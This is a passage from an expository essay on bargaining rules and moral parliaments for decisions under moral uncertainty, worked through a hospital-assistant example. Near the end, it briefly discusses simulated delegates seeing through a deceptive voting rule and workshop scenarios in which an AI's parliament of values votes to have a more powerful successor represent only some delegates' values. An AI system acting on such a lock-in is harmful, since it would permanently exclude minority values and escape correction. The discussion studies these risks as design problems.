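Since a logarithm turns a product into a sum, the Nash solution is also the outcome that maximises

p₁ log(u₁(x) − d₁) + p₂ log(u₂(x) − d₂) + … + pₙ log(uₙ(x) − dₙ)

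The Nash rule looks like the weighted sum from the previous section, except that it adds the logarithms of the parties' gains. A logarithm rises steeply near zero and more slowly after that, so raising a party's gain from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8. The rule therefore tends to favour outcomes that give every party a reasonable gain over outcomes that are very good for one party and poor for another. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this risk aversion about moral uncertainty. When the parties are stakeholders, it means giving extra weight to whoever is gaining least.

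An example with two acts and a chance event with even odds shows how the Nash rule can differ from a weighted sum. If the event happens, act *a* scores 2 for party 1 and 1 for party 2, and if it doesn't, the scores are reversed. Act *b* scores 2 for party 1 and 1 for party 2 either way. If each party has a weight of 1/2, the weighted sum of expected scores is 1.5 for both acts. The Nash product raises each party's expected gain over the disagreement point to the power of its weight, then multiplies the results. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), it is 1.5 for *a* and about 1.41 for *b*, so the rule prefers *a*.

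But after the event, *a* leaves one party with 2 and the other with 1, just as *b* does. *a* is safer only in that both parties have the same average score.

### Splitting the money or tossing for it

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt base their main objection on a case in which James has a fixed charity budget and can't decide whether poverty relief or animal welfare does more good. Suppose the view that favours poverty relief has a weight of 0.6, and each view's score is the share of the money that goes to its cause. The weighted sum then gives everything to poverty relief. Many people would rather split the money, and the Nash solution recommends a 60–40 split if the disagreement point is (0, 0). In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) defend splitting in proportion to credence, noting that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars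 in roughly this way.

But the Nash rule ranks the split equally with a lottery that gives the whole budget to poverty relief with probability 0.6 and to animal welfare with probability 0.4. Both plans give the two views average scores of 0.6 and 0.4, and the rule uses only these averages. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to let a weighted coin decide where all the money goes.

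They are surely right about that, but the weighted sum doesn't distinguish the two plans either. It rates both at 0.52, below giving everything to poverty relief, at 0.6. Any rule based only on average scores must rate the split and the lottery equally. So the objection shows that the Nash rule recommends splitting for a reason that most people who split would not recognise, but it doesn't show that the weighted sum handles the comparison better.

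A more familiar reason to split the money is that each extra dollar does less good than the last. Suppose each view's score is the square root of its cause's share. The 60–40 split then scores about 0.77 and 0.63, while the lottery still averages 0.6 and 0.4, so both views prefer the split. The Nash rule keeps the 60–40 split, and the weighted sum now splits too, at about 69–31. Greaves, in a set of lecture slides titled *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, notes that the weighted sum can recommend hedging when returns diminish. Greaves adds that people want to hedge just as much when they are unsure about facts, and the Nash rule does not hedge against that kind of doubt. Together, these points greatly weaken the argument that the Nash rule must be right because people like to split.

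Proportional splitting can also waste money when two causes undo each other. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor torn between the view that more births are good and the view that they are bad. If the donor gave half the money to fertility treatment and half to contraception, the effects would cancel out. Malaria nets have some value on both views, and the Nash rule funds them if the disagreement point is doing nothing and the two views have equal weight.

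One defence of tossing the coin is that, if very many donors do it, their money as a whole ends up split in roughly the right proportions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this solves a coordination problem between donors, and that one should first work out what a single unsure person ought to do. The defence seems stronger for an assistant that faces the same choice with thousands of families, because a single policy would produce the split, though each family would still get only one of the outcomes.

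When the stakeholders are real people, a lottery may also seem fair. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, considers an arbitrator who must give one indivisible item to one of two people. Under both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, tossing a coin ranks above giving the item to either person outright. An arbitrator who obeys expected utility theory, as Harsanyi's theorem assumes, can't rank the coin toss above both outcomes, because its score is the average of theirs.

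Peitler thinks the coin appeals to people for other reasons. People may like being treated even-handedly, in which case a public toss is a better outcome than the same toss in secret. A coin is also an obvious way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from choosing a friend. To set these reasons aside, Peitler suggests imagining that the arbitrator tosses the coin in secret. This test suits the hospital case, because an assistant that randomises without telling anyone doesn't provide the benefits of a public draw. But Peitler's argument doesn't rule out that a family might still care about having had a real chance, whether or not it saw the toss.

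Peitler's alternative sets each party's disagreement score to 0 and its best score to 1, then adds the scores. The paper proves that this is the only rule that satisfies a list of axioms, one of which requires the best option to remain best when lotteries are allowed. The rule also has a weighted version. The hospital's table already uses this scale, so Peitler's rule would give the same answer as the weighted sum.

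### How far stakes count

The Nash solution is sensitive to stakes only in a limited sense. Multiplying all of one party's gains by a million doesn't change it, so it doesn't reflect whether a decision matters more to one party than to another. If there are only two options and the disagreement point gives each party the value of its worse option, stakes have no effect at all. Greaves describes someone who is 90% sure that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10% sure that it is seriously wrong. Maximizing the weighted sum would probably mean not eating meat, but the Nash solution is to eat meat with 90% probability.

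With more options, the rule does respond to the relative sizes of a party's gaps between options. The rule favors B in the hospital case because each camp gives up only 0.3 of its range by accepting B over its first choice, while the other camp gains 0.7. If both camps scored B at 0.4, each would give up 0.6 for the other to gain 0.4, and the rule would mix A and C instead.

This limits the influence of a small party with enormous scores. In the previous section, a third party with a weight of 0.01 scored A and B at −100 and C at 0, which gave C the highest weighted sum instead of B. Under the Nash rule, with each party's worst score as its disagreement score, the result is a lottery with about a 98% chance of B and a 2% chance of C. Changing the party's −100 scores to −1,000,000 would not change the lottery. That is reassuring if the party is exaggerating, but if patients really are in danger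 from their relatives, a 2% chance of C gives them very little protection.

The example also depends on lotteries. Without them, A, B and C each leave some party with no gain, so all three products are 0 and the rule can't choose between them. Greaves notes a related failure that lotteries can't fix. If someone gives any weight to a theory on which all outcomes are equally good, that theory never gains anything, so the product is always 0 and the rule gives almost no guidance. Among stakeholders, the obvious remedy is to leave out any camp that doesn't care which outcome occurs, but the written rule has to include that exception.

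In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a weighted sum that equalises the spread of each party's scores to bargaining. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they call it an open question which of the two is better.

Their draft gives two reasons for preferring the weighted sum. First, the Nash rule favors compromise even when the compromise is a gamble that every party expects to end either very well or very badly, as long as the average scores are good. This seems the weaker reason, since the sum also treats a gamble the same as a safe option with the same average scores. Second, the Nash rule can give different verdicts depending on whether two decisions are treated separately or as one package, even when every party regards them as unrelated. The weighted sum avoids this problem if the parties' units stay fixed.

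## What does each party get if there is no agreement?

In a wage negotiation, the disagreement point is a matter of fact. Suppose a worker could earn $20 an hour elsewhere, and the employer would have to pay $30 for an equally good replacement. Any wage from $20 to $30 leaves both at least as well off as no deal. If the two have equal weights and their scores rise linearly with money, the Nash solution is $25. If another firm then offers the worker $26, the worker has no reason to accept less, and the solution rises to $28.

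The worker's outside offer ruled out some deals. It also led to a better deal for the worker among those that remained because, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, a party that gains little from agreeing is in a stronger bargaining position.

Moral theories have no real fallback if bargaining fails, so someone has to stipulate the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would pick whichever point makes the bargaining rule's verdicts satisfactory. Groups of people may have a real fallback, but the designer still has to decide whether it is a fair starting point.

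### The hospital from four starting points

Suppose party 1, which wants the family to hear at once, has a weight of 0.8. The table shows the Nash solution for four disagreement points. As before, A sends the relatives the diagnosis at once, B is the compromise, and C waits for the patient's consent. The scores for telephone calls are invented.

| If there is no agreement | Disagreement scores (party 1, party 2) | Nash solution | Average scores (party 1, party 2) |
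|---|---|---|---|
| Each party is taken to get its worst outcome | 0, 0 | A 33%, B 67% | 0.80, 0.47 |
| A weighted draw decides whose favourite to follow | 0.8, 0.2 | A 64%, B 36% | 0.89, 0.25 |
| Staff go back to telephoning relatives | 0.2, 0.6 | B for certain | 0.70, 0.70 |
| The assistant carries on with C | 0, 1 | C for certain | 0, 1 |

The previous section derived the one-third chance of A in the top row. For the weighted draw, let q again be the probability of A, with B otherwise. Party 1 gains 0.7 + 0.3q − 0.8, or 0.3q − 0.1, and party 2 gains 0.7(1 − q) − 0.2, or 0.5 − 0.7q. The weighted product is highest when

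0.8 × 0.3 / (0.3q − 0.1) = 0.2 × 0.7 / (0.5 − 0.7q)

Multiplying out gives 0.12 − 0.168q = 0.042q − 0.014, so q = 0.134/0.21, or about 0.64.

The lottery in the top row is worth 0.8 to party 1, the same as the draw, so party 1 now gains nothing by accepting the lottery. No single option would be acceptable to both parties either, because A gives party 2 less than 0.2, and B and C give party 1 less than 0.8. An assistant that couldn't mix options would have to use the draw.

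The draw also counts party 1's weight twice, in the exponents of the Nash product and in the disagreement point. As a result, B wins outright only when *p* is between about 0.44 and 0.56, instead of between 0.3 and 0.7.

### Worst outcomes and weighted draws

Starting from each party's worst outcome requires only the table of scores and never rules an option out. But this starting point couldn't occur in the hospital, because no policy there gives both camps 0.

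A proposal that nobody would choose can also shift this point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a grant-maker who is unsure whether all sentient animals matter or only humans. Cash transfers to poor communities score 10 on both views. Leaflets promoting veganism score 20 on the all-animals view and 0 on the humans-only view. Eradicating a disease that affects people and some animals scores 15 and 9, respectively. The worst outcomes for the two views are therefore 10 and 0. With equal weights, the Nash solution is the disease project, because its gains over those outcomes, 5 and 9, have the largest product, 45.

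Now someone applies for money to inject rats with random chemicals, which scores −50 and 0. These scores become the worst outcomes. Cash transfers then have a product of 60 × 10 = 600, against 65 × 9 = 585 for the disease project, so the money goes to cash transfers. The outcome is now worse for the all-animals view because of a proposal that had no real chance of being funded.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst outcomes only from options that allow no Pareto improvement. That excludes the rat experiments, but an applicant can get around it. Suppose a proposal combines the cash transfers with rat research that slightly benefits people, and scores −50 and 10.1. It is the best option on the humans-only view, so no other option is a Pareto improvement on it, and it has the same effect as the rat experiments. Rethink Priorities ask whether a bargaining model should let worldviews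 extort one another and, if not, how to prohibit it formally. Under this rule, anyone who can add options to the list has a way to carry out such extortion.

The weighted draw is less exposed to this, because an option that is nobody's favourite can't affect it. The assistant could also carry it out. The draw needs a further rule for ties, because a party with two equal favourites may not care which one is chosen while the other party cares a great deal.

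A more serious objection is that a cautious view can get less than its share of the credence. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd imagines a donor who gives 60% credence to a view that favours global health and 40% to one that favours fighting climate change. The climate view's score is its share of the money, but the health view is cautious, and its score is the square root of its share. The draw gives the health view a 60% chance of all the money, which is worth 0.6 to it. A guaranteed 36% is worth the same, because the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. The health view would therefore settle for less than 60%, and the Nash solution gives it only half. If bargaining starts from the worst outcomes instead of the draw, the health view gets about 43%.

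Lloyd sees no reason why a view's attitude to risk should affect its share. That seems right if the square root reflects only caution. A smaller share is easier to defend if the square root reflects diminishing returns, so that extra health spending does less and less good. Scores built from choices between lotteries don't show whether the square root reflects caution or diminishing returns.

### Doing nothing

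When the parties are people, starting from the present arrangement gives everyone a reason to join the bargain, because everyone who joins ends up at least as well off as before.

A party already content with the present arrangement can block any change. If the hospital's assistant currently waits for the patient's consent, party 2 already has its best outcome, and the Nash solution is C even if party 2 has only 1% of the weight. Doing nothing is not neutral either, because an assistant that sends no messages is following party 2's policy.

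Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also mention starting from whatever option is best on non-moral grounds. For the hospital, that might be the cheapest policy. But it would be odd if a camp's moral claims became stronger because its favourite policy happened to save staff time.

### Giving each party a share of the resources

Kaczmarek and colleagues' Moral Marketplace Theory treats each moral theory as the owner of a share of a person's money equal to the person's credence in that theory. Each owner may spend its share as it likes or make a deal with another. In their case Torn Up, Jane plans to give away her fortune but can't decide between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. Neither theory has anything to gain from a deal, so if Jane's credences are 60% and 40%, she splits the money 60–40.

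On this approach, the health view in Lloyd's example gets its full 60% however cautious it is, because it can spend its own share without the other side's agreement. A theory with a tiny weight controls only a tiny share, even if its scores are enormous. Because the weights have already set the shares, Kaczmarek and colleagues use the unweighted Nash product to settle deals.

Parties do make deals when they would otherwise undo each other's work. In the earlier example of a donor torn between fertility treatment and contraception, Kaczmarek and colleagues suppose that spending the whole fortune on one theory's favourite cause scores 10 for that theory and −10 for the other, while spending it all on malaria nets scores 3 for both. If each theory controls half the money and they make no deal, both end up with 0, so they agree to spend everything on nets.

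The bargain changes if the theories control unequal shares of the money. If the theory that favours births has 80%, the scores without a deal are 6 for that theory and −6 for the other. The theory that favours births would then lose by agreeing to spend everything on nets, which would give it only 3. The unweighted Nash solution spends about 56% on fertility treatment and 44% on nets, for scores of about 6.9 and −4.3. Both theories do better than without a deal, but the theory with less money still gets an outcome it ranks below doing nothing.

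A party that doesn't care how its share is spent also has nothing to bargain for. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe someone saving for a car who mostly accepts common-sense morality, on which giving the money to charity is good but optional. The person also has some credence in Peter Singer's view that people should give away most of what they can spare. On the Singer view, the common-sense view's share should go to charity too, but the Singer view has nothing to offer in return. Their bargaining theory therefore permits the person either to give everything or to give only the Singer view's share and spend the rest on the car.

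Lloyd's property-rights theory has the same basic structure. Lloyd credits some of the ideas to earlier blog posts by Holden Karnofsky and Michael Plant. Plant later co-wrote the Moral Marketplace paper. Lloyd replaces the Nash solution with a rule that needs only each party's ranking of the possible deals. For each deal, the rule finds the fraction of possible deals that each party likes no better, then picks the deal whose lowest fraction is highest. The rule can therefore include theories that violate the axioms of expected utility theory.

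Lloyd's parties can also trade across time. In one example, two equally weighted theories share 100 units of a resource now and another 100 later. One theory assigns the most value to a project available only now, and the other to a project available only later. Each theory scores 750 if it spends its own half both times, but 1,100 if they put everything into the first theory's project now and everything into the second's later.

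But the donor's credences may change in between. Lloyd would recalculate the deal as if the donor had always had the new credences, so that old opinions don't govern present choices. This is reasonable when the parties to the deal are one person's moral theories, but harder to accept when they are people. A camp that gave way last year in return for a promise has a complaint if the hospital cancels the promise because some of the camp's members have since changed their minds.

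Lloyd prefers to derive the disagreement point from fair ownership instead of choosing whichever point gives attractive verdicts. This is less arbitrary, but proportional splitting is still built into the starting point, so anyone who doubts that credence should give ownership will also doubt the result. The model fits best where there are real budgets. Rethink Priorities find it somewhat odd to picture each of a person's beliefs controlling part of that person's actions, but they consider bargaining a more literal description of groups such as charities, whose members control some resources.

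### Decisions that can't be divided

The hospital can't divide a diagnosis among the parties as it could divide money. For such cases, Lloyd and Kaczmarek et al. both replace the shares of money with a lottery in which each party's chance of deciding equals its weight. The parties can make deals before the draw.

Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate this with a flood that threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. The decision-maker is evenly split between Singer's view, which counts the animals equally, and Shelly Kagan's, which counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. Blocking the giraffes' shaft saves them and scores 10 on both views. Blocking the canaries' shaft scores 20 on Singer's view and 5 on Kagan's. The expected score from a random draw between the two parties is 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Leaving both shafts open saves some of each species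 and scores 16 and 8, so the parties agree to leave them open whoever wins the draw.

Sometimes no deal is possible. Suppose someone has 10% credence in a view that requires pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and 90% credence in a view that forbids it. The lottery then gives a 10% chance of pushing him. Of the three philosophers, one finds this result plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

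They offer an alternative that doesn't randomise, in which the parties bargain as before but the decision-maker takes whichever option has the highest probability, so nobody pushes the man. If only A and C are available, the hospital assistant again switches suddenly when the other camp becomes the larger one. The rule can also discard a compromise. With B available and *p* at 0.8, the unweighted Nash solution gives A about 52% and B about 48%, so the assistant would follow A every time.

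Lloyd keeps the lottery but holds a separate draw for each indivisible unit. With many units, the results come close to a proportional split.

### Bargaining over the whole future

The choice of disagreement point becomes harder when the bargain covers everything people care about. *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (John, 2025) proposes aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a process that responds to every person's entire set of values, so that a majority could not eliminate what a small minority cares about. Comments on the post discuss a single global Nash bargain, in which people could concede matters they care little about in return for what they value most.

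One participant had helped build Nash bargaining into a working moral parliament, which divided a budget among worldviews. They reported that the results were very sensitive to the default and that true bargains could be rare. When the default let each worldview spend its own share of the budget, each could often fund a project that suited it well, so any change left at least one worldview worse off. A neutral default of zero produced compromises, but many worldviews would have preferred to keep their share.

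For humanity as a whole, one possible default is no future. But anti-natalists, who think it wrong to create new people, might be happy with that, so it would be hard to find a bargain they would accept. If the default is that the world carries on as it is, people who like the present course can likewise block changes by refusing to agree.

The same participant gave an example in which changing the default reverses the result. One worldview cares about suffering everywhere and the other only about what happens nearby. Measured from the present course, the first policy gives them gains of 2 and 10, and the second gives them 4 and 6. The second policy has the higher product, 24 against 20. Measured from the worst possible outcome, the gains are 10,002 and 12 under the first policy and 10,004 and 8 under the second. The first policy now has the higher product, about 120,000 against 80,000, because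 adding two points to a gain of 10,000 barely changes the product.

John, posting as tylermjohn, agreed that "defaults are a problem", especially in large decisions involving many people. John expected that making the problem tractable would mean sacrificing someone or some desirable property. John cared more about the extra weight the Nash rule gives to those who gain least than about the rest of the set-up, but conceded that some people would have no self-interested reason to take part unless they were guaranteed to do at least as well as they would at the disagreement point.

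That concession weakens one of the arguments for the proposal. John's post warns that if everyone tries to align AGI to their own values, they will race to build it first. People who expect to lose from the bargain would still have a reason to race. The participant also raised the possibility of excluding obstinate minorities, which would make agreement easier but would break the proposal's promise that everyone's values will have some place in the future.

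## How does a moral parliament reach a decision?

A moral parliament starts with the negotiation, whereas the Nash rule selects a deal without describing how anyone would reach it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea of a moral parliament in 2006 as a way to handle moral uncertainty, and developed it with Toby Ord. Bostrom published a short sketch of it on a blog in 2009.

Bostrom's example is a person who gives 90% credence to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism. The egoist delegates win most votes, but the utilitarian delegates trade their influence on minor issues for concessions on the issues they think matter most. The person might therefore live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on threats to humanity's survival.

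*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes Bostrom's admission that the model was imprecise. Bostrom wanted to rule out blackmail between delegates but hadn't fully worked out how, and had no rule for setting the agenda. Newberry and Ord filled in some of the gaps in 2021. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Each party gets delegates in proportion to its weight. If *p* is 0.6 in the hospital, party 1 has 60 delegates out of 100 and party 2 has 40.
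2. A motion puts a decision and its options before the parliament. Common sense determines which decisions deserve a motion.
3. The delegates negotiate. They can trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise.
4. Each delegate votes for one option.
5. Each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

The last two steps are *proportional chances voting*. Amar (1984) had explored a similar idea for electing legislators, "lottery voting", in which officials would draw one ballot at random to choose the winner. Voting theorists also call this kind of method "random dictator". Newberry and Ord avoid that name because their delegates bargain first, so the winning vote may be for a compromise.

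### Why a majority would bargain

Under majority rule, party 1's 60 delegates can pass A, which sends the relatives the diagnosis at once, and ignore everyone else. Under proportional chances voting, if nobody makes a deal, A has a 60% chance of winning and C, which waits for the patient's consent, has 40%. Party 1 then averages 0.6 and party 2 averages 0.4. If all 100 delegates vote for the compromise B instead, both parties get 0.7.

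Small minorities can trade votes too, because each vote adds one percentage point to an option's probability of being chosen. Suppose party 1 has 95 delegates and party 2 has five. If one of party 1's delegates switches from A to B, party 1's average falls by 0.003. If one of party 2's delegates switches from C to B in return, party 1's average rises by 0.007. Party 2 likewise loses 0.003 from its own delegate's switch and gains 0.007 from the other, so each exchange raises both averages by 0.004. After five exchanges, 90 delegates vote for A and 10 for B. Party 1's average has risen from 0.95 to 0.97, and party 2's from 0.05 to 0.07.

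Delegates can gain more by trading across motions. Greaves gives an example in which utilitarianism and common-sense morality have equal weight and there are two decisions to make: whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to local people in need or to work that reduces existential risk. The donation decision matters far more under utilitarianism, while the killing decision matters far more under common-sense morality.

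| Package | Utilitarian score | Common-sense score |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, donate to existential-risk work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, donate to existential-risk work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, donate locally | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, donate locally | −10 | 10 |

Without a deal, both theories average 0. If each gives way on the decision it cares less about, both get 9.

The lottery gives delegates a reason to make a deal, but doesn't determine which one. In the hospital, where the parties have 60 and 40 delegates, party 1 could insist on some votes for A. Any deal in which 0 to 42 delegates vote for A and the rest for B would leave both parties at least as well off as no deal. Greaves chooses among these deals with the weighted Nash solution, using the lottery without a deal as the disagreement point. That gives about 12 votes for A and 88 for B.

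The lottery also gives delegates no reason to keep their promises. If party 2 votes for B as agreed but party 1 votes for A, party 1 averages 0.88 and party 2 only 0.28. If party 2 cheats instead, it averages 0.82 and party 1 averages 0.42. Each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. A philosopher can assume that imaginary delegates keep their word, but a hospital would need a way to enforce the deal.

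### Pretending there will be a lottery

A real lottery will sometimes choose an option that almost nobody supports. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord adopt a trick from Bostrom's sketch, in which the delegates negotiate and vote as if there will be a lottery, but the option with the most votes wins. They admit that members of a real parliament would eventually notice, but say one can stipulate that the imaginary delegates don't know.

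In the hospital with 60 and 40 delegates, the trick works well. If the negotiation ends with 12 votes for A and 88 for B, B wins for certain. But if party 1 has 80 delegates, the same kind of negotiation gives A about 64 votes and B about 36, because all 20 of party 2's delegates switch from C to B in return for 16 of party 1's votes. A then wins, and party 2 gets nothing for its concession. The final majority step also means that a small change in the votes can change which option wins.

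The trick can also split the vote. Suppose B isn't available, and party 1's 60 delegates divide equally over whether to telephone the relatives or write to them. They care much more about telling the family at once than about how to do it. If they expect a lottery, they have no need to unite, because the chance of telling the family is 60% whether or not they do. But when the hospital counts the votes, C wins 40 to 30 to 30. Newberry and Ord say that, unlike the favourite-theory rule, their parliament doesn't depend on how one sorts views into theories. That holds only for varieties of a view that agree exactly about the decision at hand. Participants in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* suggested voting on two options at a time, or letting delegates approve several options.

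Whether an AI could use the pretended lottery depends on what its delegates are. If the AI only calculates what ideal negotiators would agree to and then takes the option with the most votes, the pretence deceives nobody because it is just a step in the calculation.

If the delegates are simulated agents that reason for themselves, they may discover the rule. They could infer it from earlier decisions, or a language model playing a delegate could have read about the trick in its training data. Suspicion alone would be enough to stop a deal. Suppose party 1 has 60 delegates who think there is a probability *r* that the option with the most votes wins. If they refuse to deal, they expect an average of *r* + 0.6(1 − *r*), which exceeds the 0.7 they would get from B once *r* is above 0.25. The designer could erase the delegates' memories between sessions, but would also have to keep them from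 working out the rule again each time.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion doubted that intelligent delegates would improve the parliament's decisions, because they might find unexpected strategies. The participant suggested giving each delegate a fixed algorithm for accepting deals, or replacing the whole parliament with one. Either change would remove that risk, but the designer would then have to specify the terms of a good compromise in advance, when the delegates were supposed to find them by negotiating.

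With real stakeholders, the pretence would mean lying to them about how much their votes count. It would also stop working once the 60% learned that they could get A by refusing every offer. Heitzig and Simmons (2010), in *Some chance for consensus*, describe almost the same situation in a group of ten, where six people favour one option, four favour another, and everyone likes a third nearly as much as their favourite. If the majority's favourite wins when talks fail, the six have a reason to block the compromise.

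Their solution uses a real lottery, but only as a fallback. Everyone submits a consensus ballot and a fallback ballot. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, it wins. Otherwise, a randomly drawn fallback ballot decides. This also removes the reason to cheat, because if one person breaks the agreement, the lottery decides. In the hospital, both parties would name B whenever *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7, so B would win without a lottery.

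But a single stubborn voter can block a consensus. *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) describes a method that lets voters make their approval conditional on other people's. Each voter rates every option from 0 to 100. A rating of 13 means the voter counts as approving the option if fewer than 13% of voters don't approve it. The method works out who approves what, then draws one voter's ballot at random. Of the options that voter approves, the one with the most approvals overall wins. If enough others withdraw their support for a compromise, a voter's own support lapses too, and their vote returns to their favourite.

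A majority may still prefer majority rule. Heitzig and colleagues had 616 people vote in groups of five on how to divide money. After eight rounds with each method, 32% chose the conditional method over ordinary plurality voting. People whose position in the game usually put them in the majority were more likely to choose plurality voting. Average earnings were nearly the same, at 35.5 points a round under the conditional method and 36.3 under plurality voting. The majority's reluctance is therefore easier to explain by how the money was divided than by the total. A hospital that asked its stakeholders to choose the rule by majority vote could expect similar resistance.

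### Kira's Dinner

Newberry and Ord test their parliament on the example of Kira, who must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She divides her credence among four views. Three of them permit only the option that produces the most welfare but disagree about whose welfare counts, and the fourth forbids eating pork.

| View | Whose welfare counts, or what it forbids | Delegates | What it permits |
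|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | Humans only | 40 | Pork pie |
| Vertebrate Welfare | Humans and many other animals, including pigs, but not clams | 30 | Linguine |
| Animal Welfare | All animals, including clams | 10 | Lentil curry |
| No Pork | Forbids eating pork | 20 | Linguine or lentil curry |

The favourite-theory rule chooses the pork pie because Human Welfare has the most weight. The favourite-option rule chooses linguine because views with a combined weight of 0.5 permit it. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose lentil curry. Sixty delegates strongly oppose the pie, and the ten from Animal Welfare strongly oppose the linguine. Nobody strongly opposes the curry, although Human Welfare ranks it last because Kira would enjoy it least.

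They acknowledge that the example lacks the detail needed for a formal verdict. Adding some detail makes the curry look less likely. Suppose the No Pork delegates vote for curry if there is no deal. The lottery then has a 40% chance of pie, 30% of linguine and 30% of curry. Curry is Human Welfare's worst option, so its delegates would prefer any such lottery to the certainty of curry. They would never accept a deal to serve it if dinner were the only thing on the agenda.

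They might accept linguine. We can set Human Welfare's scores at 1 for pie, 0 for curry and *s* for linguine. If its delegates join those of Vertebrate Welfare and No Pork, linguine gets 90 votes and its average score goes from 0.4 + 0.3*s* to 0.9*s* for Human Welfare, which is an improvement if *s* is above two-thirds. The other two groups also gain, and only Animal Welfare is left out.

Curry becomes a more plausible outcome if the Human Welfare delegates can trade their votes on dinner for votes on something they care about more. Newberry and Ord allow such trades and describe Human Welfare's stakes in the meal as mild. But the verdict then depends on what else is on the agenda. Without deals, Kira would even get the pork pie under the pretended lottery, by 40 votes to 30 for each of the other dishes.

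The same weakness appears in a simpler case from the LessWrong discussion. Option A is vastly worse than option B under one theory, but a tiny bit better under a slightly more probable theory. If this is the only decision, the delegates have nothing to trade, and A wins the majority vote. Participants suggested having the delegates agree on a policy before they know which decisions will come up, or adding dummy motions that nobody will carry out. Both suggestions give the delegates for the theory with more at stake something to trade.

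### Does a parliament find more compromises?

Newberry and Ord argue that a weighted sum tends to choose extreme options, whereas a parliament can find compromises. They imagine two theories and two options, with each option excellent on one theory and barely acceptable on the other. On a graph with one theory's scores on each axis, a weighted sum can never choose a compromise below the straight line between these two extremes. It can choose a compromise above the line, but they say only for a narrow range of weights and exchange rates between the theories' units.

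In the hospital, that range isn't very narrow, since the weighted sum chooses B whenever *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7. The parliament chooses B over only a slightly wider range, between about 0.26 and 0.74, if its delegates reach the weighted Nash solution and the option with the most votes wins. The argument is stronger for a compromise that lies close to the line. If both parties scored B at 0.55, the weighted sum would choose it only when *p* was between 0.45 and 0.55.

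For compromises below the line, proportional chances voting does no better than the sum. Suppose both parties score B at 0.4. Without a deal, their average scores are *p* and 1 − *p*, which add up to 1. B's scores add up to only 0.8, so at every weight at least one party prefers the lottery. The delegates' dislike of gambling can't change this, because the scores already reflect it.

A parliament could still choose such a compromise through approval voting, in which each delegate approves as many options as they like and the option with the most approvals wins. If delegates approved anything that scored at least 0.4, B would win with all 100 approvals, even though both parties might have preferred a coin toss. Rethink Priorities warn that approval voting can favour watered-down options in this way. An option that 50% of voters find merely acceptable beats one that 45% consider by far the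 best.

### Other rules as parliaments

Newberry and Ord point out that many of the rival rules are parliaments with different procedures. The table shows the results some of these rules would give in the hospital case, with 60 and 40 delegates and the original scores.

| Parliamentary procedure | Equivalent rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The largest party decides everything | Favourite-theory rule | A |
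| Delegates approve every option their view permits, without deals | Favourite-option rule | A, if each view permits only its best option |
| Delegates score every option honestly, without deals, and the highest total wins | Weighted sum | B |
| Delegates rank the options, and each place in the ranking earns points | Borda count | A |
| Proportional chances voting, without deals | Weighted draw | A 60%, C 40% |
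| Proportional chances voting, with a negotiated deal | Weighted Nash solution, starting from the draw | A 12%, B 88% |

The settings within a procedure can also change the result. Rethink Priorities built an online moral parliament for dividing charity budgets. When its delegates use approval voting, they approve any option worth at least 80% of their ideal outcome by default. At that threshold, neither hospital party would approve B, and A would win by 60 to 40. At a threshold of 60%, B would win unanimously.

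The parliament's decisions are equivalent to the weighted sum only if strategic voting is banned. If party 1's delegates dishonestly scored B at 0, B's total would fall from 70 to 28, and A would win with 60. Heitzig and colleagues also note that under this method, known as range voting, a majority can get its favourite by giving every other option the lowest rating.

Newberry and Ord think that treating the rules as kinds of parliament makes them easier to compare and lets philosophers draw on political theory. They accept that one could instead take the equivalences to show that the idea adds little, since nearly every rule is a kind of parliament. The framework also shows a designer that using the weighted sum means assuming that delegates are honest and make no deals.

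### What the rules leave open

The main objection to the moral parliament is that it is underspecified. The weighted sum can be modelled on expected utility theory, which is widely accepted, but political theorists don't agree on the best parliament. Newberry and Ord concede that completing their proposal may be about as hard as solving the problem of ideal government. They reply that this is a challenge to overcome, not a decisive defect. They add that the equal difficulty of the two problems would not surprise Plato, who compared justice in the soul with justice in the state.

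That is a reasonable defence of a research programme, but someone building an AI would have to complete the rules before using them. Even a ban on blackmail is hard to write. The LessWrong discussion mentions AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's worry that a delegate could threaten to vote against something important unless others offered concessions. The ban would have to distinguish this threat from an ordinary offer to trade votes.

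The parliament also needs limits on what its members can vote to do. One participant reported on two workshops on an AI that is governed by a parliament of values and is about to build a more powerful successor. Some delegates could propose that the successor represent only their own values. The delegates included would vote for this and the rest would vote against it, so a majority could permanently shut out the minority. The workshop participants found no voting system that reliably prevented this. Banning such motions would require defining "successor" without loopholes, which the participants also found hard.

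Another participant thought the lottery might help because any party could be shut out, which would give the delegates a reason to agree in advance never to support such a motion. But a party that expected the first chance to exclude its opponents might refuse to agree.

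## How far does a small shift in opinion move the verdict?

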